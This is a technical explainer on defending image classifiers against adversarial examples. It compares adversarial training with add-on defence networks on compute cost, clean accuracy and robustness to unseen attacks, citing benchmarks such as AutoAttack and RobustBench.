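# Adversarial training versus add-on defence networks: cost, accuracy and unseen attacks

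## Adversarial examples and two ways to defend against them

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone can make them return the wrong label by making small, deliberate changes to the picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and often a person cannot tell it from the original. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit the discovery of this weakness in deep networks to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who also noticed that a change computed to fool one network could fool several others.

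Most of the defences relevant here belong to two families. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples against the classifier as it trains and teach it to label them correctly. An add-on defence leaves the trained classifier unchanged and uses a separate model to clean or screen each image before it reaches the classifier. Researchers disagree about which family protects better, and their arguments are hard to follow without knowing how they measure an attack.

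### One image and its budget

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, making 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker may change each number by at most 8, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat. But the attacker chooses the direction of each change, and thousands of small changes that all push the classifier's output the same way can make it label the image "dog". Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so they write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031.

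In symbols, let $x$ be the image, $y$ its true label and $f$ the classifier, which returns one score per class. A change $\delta$ succeeds if the highest score in $f(x+\delta)$ belongs to a class other than $y$ and $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until someone says which norm measures the change. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

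The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, so a limit on it applies to all the changes together. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, set the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

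Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on a single value changes it by half its range, about 16 times the L-infinity budget. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

These budgets are conventions, chosen small enough that the true label should not change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that these limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker might rotate a sign or put a sticker on it. They keep the limits because the limits are precise, and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A good score on these tests is therefore necessary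 for safety but not sufficient.

### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much, and what their goal is. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label.

A white-box attacker knows the network's design and all its weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, but may be able to send images to the system and read off the answers, or may compute adversarial examples on a home-made network and hope that they transfer. A cheap option for either is a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that fools the classifier on most images to which the attacker adds it. (The Perturbation Rectifying Network of 2017, an early add-on, was a response to these patterns.)

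Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For an add-on, this assumption must be stated explicitly. Akhtar and Mian define a white-box attack as one with complete knowledge of "the targeted model", which leaves it unclear whether the attacker also knows about the cleaning network in front of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define a white-box attacker as having full access to both the classifier and the defence, lacking only the outcome of any random draws the system makes at test time.

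### Projected gradient descent

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in three lines:

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the budget.
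2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then return to line 2 until the steps run out.

For the L-infinity norm, lines 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this attack the field's workhorse. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and tested with up to twenty. Four steps are enough to carry a value from its original position to the edge of the budget; the rest let the attack change its mind about direction as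 other pixels move. The older fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full size and stops.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. They had restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. The conjecture needs some care, as the next few paragraphs explain, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark.

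### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specified attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 35 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count only images for which no change within the budget fools the network. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often well below the true value. Reported robust accuracy therefore depends partly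 on the attack used, and a weak attack makes any defence look good.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two weaknesses of PGD that are easy to miss. The first is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the outcome. The second is its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant causes this without changing any predicted label, so a classifier can look far more robust than it is just because its scores are large.

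Their remedy for the step size is a version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. For the loss they propose a ratio of score differences,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

in which $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio as it was.

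AutoAttack, the test suite they built from these parts, runs four attacks in order:

- the improved PGD with cross-entropy;
- the improved PGD with a version of the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

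Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The attacks need no manual tuning, so designers aren't tempted to choose settings that make their defence look stronger.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it works best on plain, deterministic networks. The RobustBench ranking excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues reason that these features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarially trained networks normally qualify, but many add-ons do not. For example, a cleaner that adds fresh random noise to every image is ineligible. For random defences, Croce and Hein built a variant of AutoAttack that averages twenty gradients at each step,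 but the RobustBench team warns that such averaging may not be enough. An AutoAttack result is therefore usually better evidence about adversarial training than about an add-on.

For the excluded systems, evaluators need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole defended system. Athalye and colleagues write many add-ons as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the input to the classifier $f$ and $g(x)$ stays close to $x$. An attacker who follows the gradient of $f$ alone is optimising against the wrong function. The adaptive attacker follows the gradient of the combination, or finds a usable substitute where $g$ has no good gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this work can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. This makes defences hard to rank, and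 it means that an add-on's robust accuracy depends on how hard, and how cleverly, somebody has tried to break it.

### Where the two families sit

In 2018 Akhtar and Mian sorted defences into three groups by what they change. Some modify the training, or the input at test time. Others modify the network itself, for instance by adding layers or replacing the loss function. The rest, called network add-ons, attach external models to a classifier without changing its weights. They also separated complete defences, which try to recover the right label, from those that only detect an attack and reject the image.

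Adversarial training falls under modified training, and Akhtar and Mian call it a "brute-force" strategy in their survey because it increases the amount of training. Rectifying networks are add-ons. Engineers train them to return the classifier's prediction on an altered image to its prediction on the original, so a perfect rectifying network would restore the classifier's mistakes along with its correct predictions. The survey's leading example is the Perturbation Rectifying Network, which Akhtar and Mian had designed with a colleague. Purification, which cleans each image with a generative model (a model trained to produce realistic images), is also an add-on, although the diffusion models now used for most purification came after the survey.

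The boundaries between the survey's categories are loose. It lists the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, the standard form of adversarial training, under modified networks. It lists JPEG compression under modified input, even though compression, like an add-on, leaves the classifier unchanged. It is more useful to group defences by whether they change the classifier's weights, because that explains much of the difference in how much computation they need.

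The two defences can be compared on computation, clean accuracy and coverage, which is the range of attacks they protect against. Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop but adds no computation to later queries. An add-on network doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it has to run on every incoming image. Which approach needs less computation overall can depend on how many images the system will handle. Both can reduce accuracy on clean images, because adversarial training changes the weights that classify them and an add-on that cleans images may damage ones that nobody attacked. Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure.

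### Three meanings of "unseen attack"

Designers of both families often claim that a defence works against unseen attacks, meaning attacks they did not use to build it. The term "unseen attacks" has at least three meanings.

An unseen attack can mean a new perturbation from a known algorithm. For example, a rectifying network trained on a few hundred universal perturbations might be evaluated against another from the same generator, or a classifier trained against seven-step PGD might be evaluated against PGD on a test image. Any model is expected to generalise beyond its training data in this way, and a defence that doesn't has only memorised the perturbations it was trained on.

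An unseen attack can also be a different kind of attack, one that uses another algorithm, another norm or another type of change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour. Whether it is a fair test of a defence depends on the threat model, which sets out the changes the defence claims to resist. Adversarial training aims to keep the loss low for every change within the budget, so a new algorithm that respects the budget is a fair test of the original claim. A new norm or a rotation goes beyond that claim, so Carlini and colleagues hold that its success is useful to know about but does not count as breaking the defence. That is a sound rule for judging papers, but it is less help to someone running a classifier, whose attackers are not bound by the threat model.

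An unseen attack can also be an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has studied the particular defence. The algorithm may be old and the perturbation budget unchanged. An adversarially trained classifier is a single network, so ordinary white-box PGD already attacks the whole system. When the defence is an add-on network, PGD aimed only at the classifier does not account for the add-on.

Even careful authors blur these meanings. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which trains a classifier against a learned attacker, works through the evaluation checklist of Carlini and colleagues. Under "adaptive attacks" it lists an attack made for its own model alongside one that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2016 to defeat a different defence. The older attack is a different kind from those used in training and is a reasonable test, but nobody had adapted it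 to the new model.

Much of the disagreement over which family generalises better comes from mixing up the three. Suppose one team computes attacks on a bare classifier with five algorithms, passes the results through a cleaner, and reports that its add-on generalises to unseen attacks. Another team trains a classifier against L-infinity changes, attacks it with L2 changes and full knowledge of the weights, and reports that adversarial training does not generalise. These reports do not show that the add-on generalises better, because the first team's attacker did not know about the cleaner, while the second team's attacker had a budget that the defence was not built for.

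## How adversarial training works and what it costs to run

Where ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images, adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues gave the problem the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

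Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, while the designer solves the minimization outside them. Engineers approximate the maximum with an attack, usually PGD, and train on the altered images it finds. If the attack misses a worse change, the model isn't trained against it.

One training step goes like this:

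1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on every image. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the true labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and throw the altered images away.

Engineers cannot compute adversarial examples once and store them, because the network's weights change during training. The changes that were worst for the earlier weights may no longer be the worst, so the whole attack has to run again each time the same photograph is used. These repeated attacks account for most of the computation in adversarial training.

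### Counting the passes

Training compute can be measured in forward passes, where one forward pass runs an image through the network to get its scores. Training also requires a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers. At each layer, it computes a gradient for the layer's input, which is used to calculate gradients in the previous layer, and a gradient for the layer's weights, which is used to update them. Computing each of these two gradients across the network takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary training iteration takes about as much as three forward passes. An attack step changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients and takes about as much as two.

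Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put an iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the cost of an ordinary one. Their appendix gives the parts:

| Part of one iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each forward and then back to the image | 20 |
| One pass on the clean image, which the attack uses as its reference | 1 |
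| Passes on the clean and the altered image, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, with weight gradients | 4 |
| Total | 27 |
| Ordinary training iteration | 3 |

TRADES requires the clean passes and the double-sized backward pass because its loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered copies of an image. With the plain loss of Mądry and colleagues, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 units, a little under eight times the compute of ordinary training.

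*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a higher estimate, that a $K$-step attack multiplies the computation needed for training by about $K+1$, or 11 for ten steps. This counts each attack step as a full training iteration, including weight gradients that the attack doesn't use. Whether a training run computes those gradients depends on the code. For a seven-step attack with the plain loss, the lower count, which omits them, predicts a factor of 5.7, and the $K+1$ rule predicts 8. The paper reports 5,418 minutes for such a run and 780 for ordinary training, a factor of 6.9. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives times per epoch (one pass through the training set) that imply a factor of almost exactly 8.

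A second calculation supports the figure of 27 forward passes per image. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their training runs used close to 7,822 operations per parameter per image. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that one forward pass through the same kind of network, with 266 million parameters, takes 77.6 billion operations, or about 292 per parameter. Dividing 7,822 by 292 gives 26.8 forward passes per image.

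### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues observed that every weight update already includes a backward pass on the altered image. That pass can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. But this allows only one attack step per weight update, so the attack is weak.

They get round this by using the same batch $m$ times in a row. Each time, one backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, so the attack builds up over several steps while the network trains. They then divide the number of epochs by $m$, so the total work stays the same. The final perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next.

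On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$ replays, training took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The network had a robust accuracy of 46.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for a network trained on seven-step PGD for 5,418 minutes. But as $m$ rises from 2 to 10, clean accuracy falls from 91.5% to 83.9%, and robust accuracy stops improving at $m = 8$.

The saving mattered most for ImageNet. Two earlier groups had used 128 and 53 data-centre GPUs to train robust ImageNet classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues trained one in about two days on a single workstation with four GPUs.

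### Single-step training

Wong and colleagues made the single-step fast gradient sign method usable for training with a small change. Researchers had given up on it because the resulting networks resisted that attack but no stronger ones. Wong and colleagues start from a random point within the 8/255 budget, take one step of 10/255, and pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Each batch needs one backward pass for the perturbation and another for the weights, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

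They also borrowed two techniques from fast-training competitions: a learning rate that rises and falls once over the run, and half-precision arithmetic. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one consumer graphics card. The public code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

Very little of that gap comes from the cheaper attack. When Wong and colleagues gave all the methods the same tricks, the times to reach 45% were much closer:

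| Attack during training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| "Free", $m = 8$ | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The single-step attack was less than three times as fast as seven-step PGD. The rest of the speedup came from a different network, faster arithmetic and a schedule of 10 epochs instead of 205. The 45% threshold also favours single-step training. In longer runs, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while single-step training reached 46.1% in 12. Wong and colleagues call the two equally effective, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of more than four points in their own results.

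Single-step training had a clearer advantage on ImageNet. With a budget of 2/255, it took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs and gave 43.4% robust accuracy, while free training took 52 hours on the same machine and gave 43.3%. At 4/255, the budget that RobustBench uses, robust accuracy fell to about 30% for both methods. These results date from 2019 and 2020, and the networks were small by present standards.

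### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail completely. Wong and colleagues trained one network with attacks that started from the unaltered image instead of a random point. It classified 85% of clean images correctly but none of the images attacked with PGD. Training with a random start and a step of 16/255, which pushes every value to the limit of the budget, also resulted in zero accuracy under PGD.

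Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, often within one epoch, robust accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training. An engineer who watches only the training loss would not notice the problem. They suggested periodically running PGD on a small batch and stopping training when accuracy falls, which gave robust accuracy of 39% to 40% in the two set-ups that had failed.

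A random start delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) doubled the budget to 16/255 and got 22.2% robust accuracy from single-step training with a random start, against 30.7% from ten-step PGD. They also disputed why random starts help. Wong and colleagues thought that the altered images have to cover the whole budget, and that attacks without a random start reach only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps by making the average change shorter, not by adding variety. A single gradient step relies on a straight-line estimate of the loss, which is more accurate over a short distance.

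*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the collapse and some support for the second explanation. It reports attacks on a collapsed network, trained with a fixed budget, using single steps of different sizes. A step of 2/255 often fooled the network, while a step of 6/255 mostly did not. The network had learned to give the right answer where the training attack landed, but the loss between the original input and that point had become so uneven that a smaller change could do more damage than a larger one.

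Their method adapts the step size to the shape of the loss. It compares the gradients at the start and end of the attack, both of which training computes anyway. If they point in similar directions, the loss is nearly straight and a long step is safe; otherwise, the method shortens the step. This similarity can also serve as a warning, since in one run it began to fall about 50 batches before robust accuracy did. Teymourian and colleagues also draw a random step size for each pixel value, and they credit both the randomness and the adaptation for the method's performance. Their tests of each part suggest that nearly all the benefit comes from the adaptation. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 45.4% without the random sizes, and to 17.2% without the adaptive step.

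That test used PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples. Many remedies that prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10 fail on other datasets. One of them penalises what *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls abnormal adversarial examples, altered training images on which the attack has lowered the loss when it should have raised it. The remedy suppresses these early because a few of them appear before the collapse. In the PathMNIST comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, it ended with 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA kept 35.5% with the same settings that it used on every other dataset.

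Other recent studies describe what changes inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger pattern. In this comparison, the training perturbation is the trigger.

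*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. At the end of the collapse, robust accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack was still 86%, so anyone testing only with that attack would have thought the defence was excellent.

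Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which many training recipes keep anyway, and this averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, although more than two thirds of the robustness disappeared. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the loss was nearly flat along this line, so training did not move the weights back.

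After each epoch, Pan's method measures robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the averaged weights. The result can be sensitive to the timing of this reset. One run finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8-point threshold, but at 7.9% with a 10-point threshold, because it reset an epoch later, when the averaged weights had also lost robustness.

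Pan compares the results with those of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which puts more than twenty fast methods through the same training schedule on the same networks, without extra data. All the figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
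| Single step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| NuAT, an earlier single-step method | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Averaging the weights adds about six points to multi-step training on CIFAR-10, far more than the gap between multi-step and single-step training. Results for the plain single-step method vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than five points. NuAT nearly matches the best methods on CIFAR-10 but does badly on the two harder datasets, the same pattern that Teymourian and colleagues found.

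Pan's result is promising, but it comes from only four runs on each CIFAR dataset and three on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate on CIFAR-10 could be as high as 53%, even though none of the four runs collapsed. The reset also fails with the plain single-step method, because the average drifts along with the weights. It has to be combined with a more complex loss, whose settings differ between datasets. One run with that loss alone collapsed on the test images while its held-out score stayed high, so the reset would have missed it.

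All this has reduced the time that single-step training saves. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, the strongest of the simpler single-step methods take 0.7 to 0.8, and multi-step PGD takes about two. Single-step training now saves roughly half the time, and engineers still have to run a multi-step attack regularly to check that the defence still works.

### What more computation buys

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using more than 10,000 GPU hours, to estimate how far robustness would rise with much larger networks and much more data. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and added a million synthetic images to some runs. They fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack result at each level of computation and found that robust accuracy grew as the number of operations to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation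 multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, which would take a classifier from 60% to a little over 61%. The electricity bill grew almost in proportion to the computation.

Their best model, however, reached only 60.1%, when others had already published results of 71%. They also tried to reproduce an earlier model with a reported accuracy of 63.6% and got 59.9%, despite checking their code against the original. So their curve may describe their own training set-up as much as adversarial training in general. Their runs with synthetic images improved faster with computation than those without.

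Bartoldson and colleagues followed up that last point on a much larger scale. They made 238 training runs with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images from each of several image generators. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by how far their statistics differ from those of real CIFAR-10 pictures. For perfect synthetic images, their main fit predicts the loss under attack as

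$$L(N,D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both costs some 370 times the computation.

The fit was still useful, because it implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. That network had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.6%. The largest run used 300 million distinct synthetic images, some more than once, and over $10^{21}$ operations. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, the best CIFAR-10 result reported when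 the work appeared in 2024.

More computation cannot reduce the loss below 0.48, the last term of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy with a linear equation, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives just under 90% at a loss of 0.48. Getting close to that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024.

Both numbers depend on somewhat doubtful assumptions. The 90% ceiling assumes a flawless image generator. For one of the generators actually used, the fitted floor is 0.56, which the same line converts to about 84%. An alternative formula that fitted the data comparably well puts the perfect-data floor at 0.52, or about 87%. The estimate of $10^{30}$ extends a curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so it is better evidence that present methods won't reach the ceiling than of what reaching it would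 take.

### When the label is no longer right

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that attacks sometimes change what a picture shows, even though the budget is meant to be too small for that. This would help explain why the ceiling is below 100%. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and they asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the altered versions. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

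This happens because the network is robust. An attacker can fool an undefended classifier with patterns that mean nothing to a person. Those patterns no longer work on a well-trained robust network, so the attack has to change features that people also use. On a blurry image of 32 by 32 pixels, such changes can sometimes make a horse look like something else.

Assuming the people would have correctly classified every altered image that the model got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%. That is close to the predicted ceiling, perhaps suspiciously close. The three people were members of the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are hard to read even before an attack. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would fare against an attack designed for them. The count of invalid images is a firmer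 result. Excluding those 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Part of the gap between today's classifiers and 100% therefore comes from the attack budget, since a classifier could score 100% on this test only by agreeing with labels that people reject.

### The cost of each query

After training, the robust network needs one forward pass per query, like any ordinary network of its design. An add-on needs more compute per query, and the section on diffusion models gives the number of queries at which this difference offsets the compute used for training.

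The saving is smaller if the designer needs a bigger network to reach the desired robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a forward pass through their largest network took more than seven times as many operations as one through their smallest, and those extra operations are needed for every image. Some of this computation can be shifted to training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size for a given computing budget can reach the same loss if it trains on more images, using about 10% more computation in total. This is usually worthwhile for a classifier that will process millions of images.

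## How much ordinary accuracy adversarial training gives up

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Robustness papers report the defended network's accuracy on these images but rarely give the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowered accuracy.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, tried to supply the missing number. Bunzel took 186 models from the four tracks of the RobustBench ranking and compared the clean accuracy of each with that of several ordinary classifiers. The losses below are averages in percentage points:

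| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the same architecture | Loss against the median ordinary model | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.59 | 11.41 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.50 | 7.11 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.47 | 24.34 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.52 | 9.48 | 17.88 |

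The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. Someone choosing a classifier for a product might care about the last column, since they could use the most accurate model available if they didn't need robustness. But that model often has a newer design and far more training data, so a typical robust network would trail it even after ordinary training. For example, WideResNet-28-10, a network that robustness researchers often use, reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Comparing models with the same architecture removes this 3.5-point gap, which has nothing to do with adversarial training.

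The matched comparison may understate the loss of accuracy. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track used extra training data, while the ordinary scores mostly come from networks trained on the standard set. Those networks would probably have improved with the extra data too. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used scores from an older training recipe, which has a similar effect on the comparison.

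About half the matches are also approximate. Bunzel found an ordinary score for the exact architecture of 90 models and used a related network for another 94. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 has no published ordinary score, so the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 takes its place. This can produce odd results, such as the most robust model on the L2 track appearing 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. With exact matches only, the average losses are 7.92, 4.04, 13.96 and 8.52 points, in the order of the table. The CIFAR-100 figure changes most, but it is then based on only ten models.

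Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The tables are more credible, because Bartoldson and colleagues' best model is far above 64%.

RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, so the averages don't cover later methods. They also include many old models, and the losses have shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity attacks average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest loss against that model on this track, at 4.3 points.

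A more direct way to measure the loss is to train one network both ways. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did this with a small network on CIFAR-10, using PGD in training and a different L-infinity budget for each run:

| Budget in training and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
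| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

With ordinary training, the network had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at the smallest budget and 12.6 at the largest. Using unaltered images for half of each training batch recovered about five of those 12.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by more than four. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about two points, even with a budget of 0.3.

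### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of accuracy may come from the data rather than a flaw in the training method. They built a simple classification task in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

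The first feature, $x_1$, is large, and with $p = 0.95$ a classifier that looks only at it is correct 95% of the time. Each of the other features is a random number with a spread of 1 and an average shifted very slightly towards the correct label. One of these features alone is almost useless, but a classifier can average thousands of them.

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the average of the features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training would favour this classifier.

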